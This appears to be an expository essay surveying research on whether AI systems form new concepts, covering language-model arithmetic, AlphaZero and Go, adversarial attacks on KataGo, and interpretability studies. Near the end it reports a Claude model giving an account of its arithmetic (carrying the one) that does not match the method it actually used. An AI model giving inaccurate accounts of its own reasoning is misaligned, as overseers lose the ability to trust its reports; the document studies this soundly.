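It is easier to hide one simple concept from a model than two centuries of physics. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested whether language models could discover zero. They trained a model with 124 million parameters on a large collection of web text from which they had removed digits and mathematical symbols. They then taught it arithmetic from 10,000 problems such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. None of the problems used zero as a number, though the symbol 0 did appear at the end of answers such as 10. Finally, they gave the model problems such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0.

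The model did not generalise to zero, and neither did models without language training. When the researchers held out other digits instead, the models did generalise to them, so the difficulty was specific to zero. Performance improved substantially after training on tens or hundreds of examples that included zero. Prior training on language roughly halved the number of examples needed.

This does test a new concept, although zero was new only to the model. The model learned it quickly from examples but did not produce it unaided. People had the same difficulty. The Babylonians used a symbol to mark an empty place in a number, much as the model used the 0 in 10. Yet some 2,400 years passed between the origins of zero and 628, when the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta set out rules for it as a number.

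Zeng and colleagues tested models that had a design from 2019 and were far smaller than current ones. The models had to answer immediately, without trying an idea and learning whether it worked. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) cites the experiment in arguing that new abstractions may require new designs as well as greater scale. It also suggests that human-like limits on thought might help a machine find such abstractions, which is similar to Neil Lawrence's argument about the narrow channels through which people communicate. The experiment is consistent with both of the paper's suggestions but is too small to confirm either.

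Larger models can follow abstract rules that contradict familiar patterns. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) gave several models written descriptions of invented languages that combined rare features with features found in no known language. Some of the models applied the rules even where ordinary language patterns pointed to a different answer. This is evidence against the view that language models only repeat surface patterns. But the researchers had stated the rules in words, so the models were combining concepts that people had given them.

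### Outplaying the players in the training data

Chess models can outperform the people they learned from. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained models to predict moves in online human games, one using only games by players rated up to 1000 and another using only games by players rated up to 1300. Both models reached a rating of around 1500.

Their method depends on how a model turns its predictions into a choice. A setting called temperature, *T*, changes each move's probability *p* to a value proportional to *p*^(1/*T*). Suppose 40% of players choose the best move in some position, while 30% choose each of two worse moves. At a temperature of 1, the model picks the best move 40% of the time, as the players do. At 0.1, it picks the best move about 90% of the time. Because the players make different mistakes, following their most common choice removes many of those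 mistakes, as a majority vote would.

A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the players' games were not varied enough. The method also fails wherever most players make the same mistake. If nearly everyone in 1600 misunderstood motion in the same way, a model trained on their writings would have repeated the error more consistently at a lower temperature. The experiment shows that a model can outperform everyone it imitates, but it does not test whether a model can form new concepts, since many players already made every good move.

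### The novelty of AI research ideas

In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues asked 49 researchers in language technology to propose one project each, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, propose projects on the same seven topics. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from scored the model's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty on average, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas.

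The advantage disappeared when people carried out the projects. In a study published in 2025, Si and colleagues randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent over 100 hours on one and wrote a short paper about it. Reviewers' scores fell much more for the AI ideas than for the human ones on every main measure, including novelty, and the human ideas ended up scoring higher on many measures. Proposals that sounded original had often left out practical problems that an experienced researcher would have foreseen.

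Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi also questioned whether such ideas were new. In 2025 they asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 research proposals that AI had written. The experts judged that 24% of the proposals paraphrased existing methods or borrowed substantially from them, without credit. Ordinary reviewers can miss this because nobody has read everything in a field.

These studies tested whether AI could propose new projects within an established field, which mostly means new combinations of known methods. Developers have since replaced the tested models with much stronger ones, so the scores are out of date. The method is still useful because it shows that first impressions of novelty are unreliable.

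### Sameness

Asking a model for more ideas does not necessarily produce more variety. In their 2024 study, Si and colleagues had a model generate 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 remained after they removed near-duplicates. This weakens the argument, common in popular accounts, that AI will surpass human imagination just by generating more ideas.

Different models also tend to produce similar ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers described time as either a river or a weaver. The researchers found similar repetition across a large set of open-ended requests. Running models from several companies may therefore add less variety than a group of independent thinkers would.

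Part of the sameness is a habit that developers can reduce. In 2025, Jiayi Zhang and colleagues traced some of it to the people who rate answers during training, who tend to prefer familiar text. When the researchers asked models to list several answers with a probability for each, the variety in creative writing rose to 1.6–2.1 times its previous level. The models could evidently produce less typical answers, much as Luchins's students could have used the short method with the water jars. But more varied metaphors still combine familiar ideas, so neither the sameness nor its reduction shows whether a model can form a new concept.

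### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Reinforcement learning is the most obvious way for a language model to go beyond its human data. Researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. They often measure this with *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

Suppose a pretrained model has a 1% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. With 256 attempts per problem, it will solve about 92% of them (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶). Now suppose reinforcement learning turns it into a model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the others. The trained model is far better than the pretrained one when each gets one attempt (60% against 1%), but worse when each gets 256 (60% against 92%).

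In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found this pattern, in a less extreme form, in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had mostly made models choose solutions they could already produce, and had made them less likely to try others.

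In the same year, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached a different conclusion with a method called ProRL. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles. On some puzzles, the trained model succeeded where the original had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. On some mathematics problems, the trained model did no better than the original when both were given many attempts, or did worse, as Yue and colleagues had found. The two results are compatible if short training on familiar problems improves existing abilities, while longer training on unfamiliar problems can add new ones.

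The measure also counts correct answers to mathematics problems that a model reached by faulty reasoning or a lucky guess, which are more likely over hundreds of attempts. When Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted only solutions with correct reasoning, models trained with reinforcement learning kept an advantage over the original models even with many attempts.

It can also be misleading to say that the original model "could already" solve something. Language models normally give every possible text some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts they would eventually write any proof. But if each token in a 1,000-token proof had a 50% chance, the whole proof would appear about once in 10³⁰¹ attempts, which is more than any computer could make. A solution that reinforcement learning makes likely may have been possible before only with an impractical number of attempts, so the training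 may have made a concept usable that the model had almost no chance of finding.

Lifan Yuan and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties in 2025 by inventing the skills themselves. They taught a model made-up operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for applying two in a row. The model learned to combine operations in ways it had not practised, including in longer sequences. Ordinary training on correct examples of the same two-step problems did not have this effect. However, the researchers had supplied every operation that the model combined.

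## Systems that learned games without human examples

AlphaZero started from the rules of a game and random parameters, so unlike a pretrained language model, it could not have copied its ideas about good play from people. That makes what it learned a better test of whether a machine can form its own concepts, at least within a game.

### AlphaGo and move 37

The first version of AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, did learn from human games. DeepMind trained its network on about 30 million positions from games between strong players, until it could predict the human's next move about 57% of the time, and then improved it through self-play. Nobody had found rules of thumb that worked well for Go, as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, so programmers had little choice but to use some kind of learning.

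AlphaGo's move 37, in its second game against Lee Sedol, was a stone placed diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Go players usually make this kind of move closer to the edge, because on the fifth line it seems to give the opponent too much territory along the edge. Some commentators first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo's network, trained on human games, estimated the chance that a person would play there at about one in 10,000. Search and self-play led AlphaGo to choose the move anyway, so its training on human games influenced its play without restricting it to moves that people were likely to make. AlphaGo won the game, and although the idea was new to professionals, they have since explained how the stone helped AlphaGo across the board.

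Two games later, Lee played a move that AlphaGo's network had also given about a one in 10,000 chance of being played, and he won the game. People, too, sometimes find moves that human players would rarely make.

In 2017 DeepMind tested what the human games had contributed by comparing AlphaGo Zero, which it trained entirely through self-play, with a network of the same design that had learned from human games. Learning from human games gave the second network a head start but later held it back. AlphaGo Zero beat it within a day, although the human-trained network remained better at predicting human moves.

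### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero applies the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a value between −1 and 1. The probability is an initial estimate of how promising the move is, and the value predicts the result of the game.

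Before each move, AlphaZero searches many possible continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions, or that it has not yet tried much. The moves it examines most are usually better than the network's first choices because the search accounts for what follows from them. AlphaZero plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine who won.

Training then adjusts the network to reduce the following quantity (plus a small penalty on large parameters):

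(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) ln *p*(*a*), summed over every move *a*

- *z* is the actual result, and *v* is the result the network predicted.
- *p*(*a*) is the network's probability for move *a*.
- π(*a*) is the share of the search that went to move *a*.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, but the search spends 25%, 12.5% and 62.5% of its effort on them. The second part of the formula is then about 1.72. If training made the network's probabilities match the search's proportions exactly, this would fall to about 0.90, and the third move would become the network's first choice. The next search would start from these improved probabilities and could improve them again. At the start of training, the network's value estimates are worthless, so the only reliable information comes from the results of finished games. This information gradually spreads back to earlier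 positions.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games and drew the rest. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000, so AlphaZero won by choosing better positions to examine. Some chess programmers complained that the match conditions handicapped Stockfish, but AlphaZero also won a later 1,000-game match under fairer conditions, with 155 wins and 6 losses.

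Four hours is a misleading measure of its experience, though. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate about 44 million games over the whole chess run. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained probes on the network's internal numbers to detect a large set of human chess concepts, such as whether a king was in danger or whether one side could take the other's queen. The probes recovered many of these concepts at least in part. They mostly failed on an untrained network, so self-play must have produced the patterns they detected.

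The researchers also measured how much each piece contributed to AlphaZero's evaluation of a position. After about 128,000 of a million training steps, the values were close to those people commonly use, in which a knight is worth about three pawns and a queen about nine. Piece values and space on the board began to influence its evaluations early, and king safety began to influence them later.

People and AlphaZero reached some of the same chess concepts independently, which suggests that these concepts reflect the structure of chess and not just the culture of chess players. A machine free of human influence might therefore still use some human concepts, because they may be useful.

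AlphaZero's choice of opening moves developed differently from that of human players. Nearly all recorded games from 1400 to 1800 begin with the same move, and players tried more alternatives over time. AlphaZero started by treating all 20 legal first moves about equally and then narrowed them down. McGrath and colleagues measure this variety in bits. Converted to an equivalent number of equally likely moves, the variety in human play rose from about 1.3 to 3.7 by the end of the twentieth century, while AlphaZero's fell from 20 to about 7. Part of the difference may come from the records, which mostly omit human beginners but include AlphaZero's early games.

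Separate training runs of AlphaZero also came to favor different moves. In one well-known opening, Black has two replies that experts consider about equally good. Two of four runs gave one reply a probability of around 90%, while the other two strongly favored the alternative. A developer who trained AlphaZero only once would have seen just one of these preferences, even though the rules of chess don't require either.

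Probes find only the concepts that researchers choose to look for. When McGrath and colleagues searched without specifying concepts in advance, they could not explain most of the patterns they found in the later layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* that, in a different chess network, accuracy in detecting human concepts fell from as much as 85% in early layers to 50–65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may contain new concepts, or familiar ones in a form that a simple probe cannot detect.

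### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to extract concepts from AlphaZero that chess players did not already have, and to teach those concepts to people. They released the study as a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), and published it in PNAS as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

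Schut and colleagues began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. These disagreements suggested ideas that AlphaZero had learned late. For each position, AlphaZero's search produced a preferred line of play and some worse ones. They then looked for a direction in the network that distinguished the preferred line from the others.

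A direction here is a list of weights, one for each number in a layer of the network. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score. If a layer had only three numbers, they might be 2, 5 and 1 in the preferred line and 2, 3 and 4 in a worse one. A direction with weights 0, 1 and 0 would then give the preferred line a score of 5 and the worse one a score of 3. The real layers had thousands of numbers, and the researchers required the preferred line to score at least as high as the worse ones at each step they compared. They reversed this requirement for plans that work by avoiding something. Among the qualifying directions, they chose the one with the least total weight, which tends to leave most weights at zero.

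Many directions found this way will be meaningless or apply to only one position. To remove them, the researchers tried to teach each candidate to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions where the concept applied. They trained the earlier version on some of these positions, along with the moves the later version chose, and then tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, because a useful concept should help more than general practice. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

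To filter for novelty, the researchers next ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network. They kept a direction only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately than the patterns from grandmasters' games could. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates would pass both filters. A direction that passes is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of grandmasters' games, but a grandmaster may still have thought of it.

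Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part in the final test. Each first tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, without verbal explanation, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | Solved afterwards |
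|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

One puzzle illustrates these ideas. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king, so the detour was useful even though it looks like a waste of time. White could later give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a bishop and a knight worth six together, and still come out ahead. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster solved none of the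 first four puzzles for this concept and two of the four after studying it.

Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, so the new part was when to combine them. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which ideas it treats as relevant to a position. They also admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for one concept have in common. In Boden's terms, these discoveries are combinational or exploratory, because the rules of chess always permitted them.

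The study is too small to establish how much the grandmasters learned. If each of the ten concepts that changed was equally likely to improve or decline, at least eight would improve by luck about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but if scores changed by whole puzzles in the pattern they describe, the standard error would be at least 0.3, making the result less certain than it looks.

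The study also had no control group of grandmasters who attempted both sets of puzzles without studying AlphaZero's solutions, or who studied unrelated ones. Some of the gain could have come from practice, an easier second set or a general expectation that the answer would be strange. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this last possibility, though they think players this strong already look for non-obvious moves. They fairly describe the study as a proof of concept.

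### Human Go since AlphaGo

More data exist for Go, where professionals have had years to study superhuman programs. In a 2023 paper, Minkyu Shin and colleagues analyzed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. Professionals' decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also departed from previously recorded sequences more often, and these new moves became better on average.

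This is good evidence that human Go had not reached its limit, despite thousands of years of play. But the study compares periods, so it cannot isolate the cause. Training methods and the pool of professionals may also have changed. Because a program graded the moves, players who had merely memorised openings that programs often play would also score better. The results could mean that people learned new concepts, or more simply that the programs' play encouraged them to try moves that tradition had ruled out. The second effect would be roughly like that of Luchins's warning on his students in the water jar experiment.

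### How superhuman Go programs lose

Superhuman programs can also lack a concept that people find easy. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program against KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could beat the attacking program.

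A Go player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until the ring can no longer be saved. More thinking time helps only partly. The attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. The trick also works on other programs, and people can use it without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo this way.

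KataGo's developer responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the updated program resisted the original attack but lost to variations of it. One new attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when that version used a great deal of search. The researchers then alternated between training a defender and training an attacker for nine rounds. A newly trained attacker still won 81% of games against the final defender at a moderate search setting, using less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. Using a different type of neural network did not remove the weakness either.

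People see the variations as nearly the same, and a novice can quickly learn to defend against all of them. The programs had to learn each shape separately, so they lacked a concept that the novice has. This supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's expectation that machine intelligence will be strange, with gaps in unexpected places.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only copies of itself rarely meets an opponent that builds these rings, so little in its training teaches it how they work. Leike and Hutter's agent with the dogmatic prior had the same kind of problem. AlphaGo Zero had a milder version, as it was late to understand ladders, simple chasing sequences that human beginners learn early. Training without human examples removes human habits, but it can also leave out knowledge that people learned from experience and passed on.

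### What carries over to other subjects

AlphaZero mastered several games with one general method. This was possible because the games have fixed rules, can be simulated perfectly and have a clear winner.

Known rules are the least important of the three. In 2020 DeepMind's MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi while learning its own model of how each game worked. But it still practised with quick, exact feedback, and the board showed everything relevant to the next move except some information about earlier moves. In physics, someone first had to decide what to measure, and deciding that force was worth measuring was much of the discovery.

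Starting without human knowledge is practical mainly where each attempt takes very little time and few resources, as in a simulated game. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in training. If learning to design a material took as many experiments, and a laboratory could run 1,000 at a time with each taking one day, the work would last about 120 years. A system with useful prior knowledge would need far fewer attempts. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, make a related point about human skills, many of which take years of sequential feedback to learn. They argue that AI systems would need new ways to simulate this experience or gather it in parallel. They put the chance of developing these by 2043 at 40%, which is a guess.

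Games have a clear winner, so a system can be rewarded without anyone judging its play. Self-play also supplies an opponent that improves at the same rate as the learner, so the task is rarely hopeless or trivial. Outside games, formal mathematics and programming come closest to these conditions because software can check the results. But checking that a proof is correct doesn't show whether the theorem is interesting, and there is no agreed way to score answers to questions such as how a hospital should divide its money.

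### What teaching cannot reveal

Any idea the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero was one humans could understand, and it was a new concept if nobody had used it before. Stronger results from a larger study with a control group would be good evidence that machines can find such concepts without human examples.

No number of these successes could show that inaccessible concepts don't exist. Schut and colleagues selected for concepts that were easy to pass on, at least to another version of AlphaZero, which excluded any that couldn't be. They also searched only for concepts encoded as directions, so they would have missed any that the network encoded in a more complicated way.

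The failures are not conclusive either. The grandmasters did not improve on five of the 13 concepts, but they had seen only four examples of each and had limited time. They might have succeeded with forty examples, a better explanation or the chance to play against AlphaZero from those positions. Some of the directions may also not have been real concepts. To argue for cognitive closure, researchers would need a concept that machines demonstrably use and that people could not apply after every reasonable teaching method had been tried. Even then, somebody might invent a better method.

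## Comparing the representations inside AI models with human concepts

Two systems can give the same answers for different reasons, so tests of behaviour cannot settle whether a model uses human concepts. Researchers therefore also study a model's internal representations.

### Methods and what they miss

Researchers have used probes to find human chess concepts in AlphaZero, but probes miss any concept that nobody thought to look for. They may also detect information that the model encodes but never uses.

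A *sparse dictionary* is a large set of directions, called features, chosen so that adding a few of them together reproduces the network's activity at any moment. Researchers don't have to list concepts in advance. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, currently 6 and 8. Six units of the direction (1, 0) plus eight of (0, 1) would reproduce them, but so would ten units of (0.6, 0.8). Training penalises the total number of units, so it leads to the second description, which uses 10 instead of 14. In 2024 Anthropic researchers used this method to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of the company's Claude models. The feature became active for text about the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it.

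A dictionary of features can miss part of what a model represents. When OpenAI researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activity with a reconstruction from 16 million features, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the computing power. Each feature in such a dictionary is a single direction, but Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture.

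The features have no names, and naming them introduces a bias towards human concepts. Usually a person or another language model reads the texts that activate a feature most and writes a short description. In 2023 OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2, and scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. Only about 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8 out of 1. The other neurons might encode concepts that people lack, but they might also respond to a mixture of familiar things, or GPT-4 may have described them badly.

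Even a good label for part of an AI model can mislead. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron" that tracked whether a product review was positive or negative. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) points out that the familiar name encourages people to assume the neuron encodes what they mean by sentiment, when the two may only partly overlap.

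Researchers can compare two systems without naming their concepts by checking which inputs each system treats as similar. This shows whether the patterns of similarity match, but not what the similarities are based on.

### Convergence between models

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) uses comparisons of models' internal representations to argue that neural networks with different training are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of one world, so a model that learned enough from either might reconstruct it.

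To compare two models, Huh and colleagues listed, for each item in a collection, the ten other items that each model represented most similarly to it. They then calculated the share of items that appeared in both lists and averaged it over the collection. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on many tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. Huh and colleagues then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its lists matched those of the vision models.

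However, the highest score was only 0.16, which means the two lists shared fewer than two items in ten. Unrelated models would score about 0.01 with 1,024 pictures, so the agreement is real but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a major difference.

They also give a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Some learners come to represent two observations, *a* and *b*, as similar to the degree given by

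ln [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))]

where P(*a*, *b*) is the probability that the two occur close together. If lightning and thunderclouds occur together four times as often as chance would predict, the value is ln 4, or about 1.39. In an idealised world where every event produces exactly one picture and one description, learners of this kind would get the same values from pictures as from words. Real pictures and descriptions don't match so neatly. No sentence conveys everything about seeing a total eclipse, and no photograph clearly expresses a belief in free speech. More detailed captions did increase the agreement between models.

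*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) narrowed the claim by showing that some similarity measures give larger models higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. If a layer has many numbers and researchers test few examples, some of the numbers will match by chance. Researchers also usually report the best-matching pair of layers, so deeper models have more chances for a high score, with 900 possible pairs between two 30-layer models.

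To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairs, so that a picture of a cat might go with a caption about a bridge, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data usually produced. For a common measure that compares the whole pattern of similarities, the correlation between the similarity score and a model's language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for the nearest-neighbour measure it stayed near 0.85. The representations in more capable models are therefore more alike in which things are close to each other, but there is little evidence that they are alike in how close those things are.

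Some of the agreement may come from the networks' shared design rather than from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random parameters scored 0.864 on one similarity measure, while trained models scored 0.612. After training, the models represented their inputs similarly but reasoned differently.

A philosophical problem would remain even with a perfect measure. Suppose a pattern inside a model becomes active for horses and also for cows at dusk. It might represent horses and misidentify the cows, or it might represent the category "horse or cow at dusk". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures of how patterns vary together cannot solve it.

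Convergence between models also doesn't show that human concepts are inevitable. People chose which photographs to take and wrote their captions, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that think like people.

### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, makes a related claim called the natural abstraction hypothesis. He argues that most details of a physical system have no effect far away, and that many kinds of mind will therefore learn the same few summaries of it. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but someone who wants to know its pressure needs only the number of molecules, the volume and the temperature. On this view, people and machines would both learn the concept of temperature because it summarises what matters.

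If the hypothesis is true, it counts against the idea that AI systems will think in wholly alien terms. But it does not imply that people already have all the natural abstractions. For most of history people could tell hot from cold but had no concept of temperature as a measurable quantity, and a machine might find other abstractions that people have not found yet. Which details matter also depends on what an agent can detect and what it is trying to do. A system that worked with individual molecules would need details that a person inflating a tyre can ignore.

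### Comparing judgements about objects

The most direct comparison between people and models uses a task in which someone sees three objects and picks the odd one out. The third object gives a context for comparing the other two. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), tomato and milk seem to belong together when the third object is a table, but perhaps not when it is wine. The data now include 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people about 1,854 objects, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). These cover under half a percent of the roughly 1.06 billion possible triplets, but researchers can predict the rest fairly well because many objects are alike.

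In a 2025 study, Changde Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million judgements about the same objects from a language model and a model that also took images. They then looked for the smallest set of dimensions that would predict each model's choices. They arrived at 66, most of which they could interpret in ordinary terms, such as whether something is an animal or food. The dimensions grouped objects much as people do and also matched patterns of activity in several areas of the human brain. Du and colleagues concluded that the models' representations were similar but not identical to human ones.

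Another 2025 study, by Florian Mahner and colleagues, used the same task with a network that classified images. The network relied much more than people did on visual properties such as colour and texture, and less on what the objects were, so a model can make similar choices to people for different reasons. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) found the opposite pattern in language models. Across 4,442 words, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed closely with people on matters such as emotion, but less on how things feel, smell or move. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, apparently because it had also learned from images.

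These studies are good evidence that models share many everyday human concepts. But the researchers chose objects and words that people already know, so they could hardly have found concepts that people don't have.

### A network that adds by rotation

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to do modular addition, and it learned a method people would not normally use. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2, but this network worked with the numbers 0 to 112. A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. The researchers found that the network used rotations instead.

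The network places each number on several circles. On circle *k*, the number *n* sits at an angle of 360° × *kn*/113. The network combines the angles for *a* and *b* using school trigonometry, in which cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, and then in effect scores every possible answer *c*:

score(*c*) = Σ cos(360° × *k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), summed over the circles

The right answer scores 1 on every circle. A single circle would be unreliable, because some wrong answers score almost as high. With *k* = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. With *k* = 42, the same answer scores −0.69, but an answer that is off by 35 scores almost 1, because 35 steps go almost exactly 13 times round the circle. That answer scores −0.37 with *k* = 1. When the scores from both circles are added, the right answer gets 2 and the two wrong answers get about 0.31 and 0.63. The network used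 about five circles. Removing them ruined its performance, while removing most of the other patterns of this type slightly improved it.

Nobody had taught the network this method, and few people would think of adding that way. But the mathematics is about two centuries old and a student can follow it, so the network used accessible ideas in an unexpected place. The example also counts against convergence, because Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that networks with slightly different designs learned another method for the same task, averaging the positions of the two numbers instead of adding their angles.

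Researchers could recognise the rotations because they already knew the mathematics. If the network had used a structure that no mathematician had studied, the numbers might have looked like noise.

### Patterns people do not see

Image classifiers often rely on patterns that people cannot see. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on photographs of the retina. Given one photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, it could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Eye doctors had not known that the photographs contained this information. The researchers could identify which parts of the image mattered, but not how those parts differed between men and women.

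The invisible patterns that Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in ordinary pictures pose a problem for the Platonic hypothesis. An alteration that fools one classifier often fools others with different designs, which the researchers attribute to separately trained networks learning the same patterns. So machines can converge on features that people don't use. A network trained to ignore such patterns has features that look more like human ones, but it is usually somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures.

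### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and argue that understanding AI will require new words. They accept that a long description in existing words might convey any machine concept. But people who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would struggle to talk about houses, and could not form words like "houseboat". A new word also reminds researchers that a machine's concept may differ from the human one it resembles.

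To show how this could work, Hewitt and colleagues added new words to Gemma, a language model from Google. A language model represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers. The researchers adjusted the numbers for each new word, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, until prompts containing the word produced the responses they wanted.

The first word meant roughly "make sure the answer has this length". In a test with requested lengths of up to several hundred words, Gemma never met the requested length without the word, but many more of its answers did when the word was included. The second word was a request for variety. When told to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma mostly chose 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of having guessed a randomly chosen target. Random guessing would have a 69% chance after ten guesses. Adding the second word made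 Gemma's guesses much more varied.

Both of those words conveyed human concepts to the machine, while the third conveyed one of the machine's concepts to humans. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma rate its own answers and trained a word for whatever separated the highest-rated answers from the lowest. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one, and when they asked for the opposite, it refused. On average, Gemma rated answers of the first kind 3.8 out of 5 and answers of the second kind 3.2.

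This shows that a word can capture a model's standard well enough for people to use it. But the standard was easy to describe in English, so the experiment gives little support to the claim that existing words are inadequate. Hewitt and colleagues also say that naming a concept is different from understanding it, and that useful new words will name things just beyond what people already know. Someone could name an inaccessible concept, but the name would not help anyone understand it.

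### Concepts a model can put into words

A model's account of how it thinks can be wrong. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that one Claude model added 36 and 59 by using one path to estimate the total and another to work out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the textbook method of carrying the one.

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which examines what parts of its own activity a model can put into words. For each token in the vocabulary, they measured how a small change in a layer's activity affected the model's tendency to produce that token, at that point or later in the text, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts. This gave them a direction for each token, which they could use to list the words a model is disposed to use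 at any moment.

When a model read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", which appeared in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 similar questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

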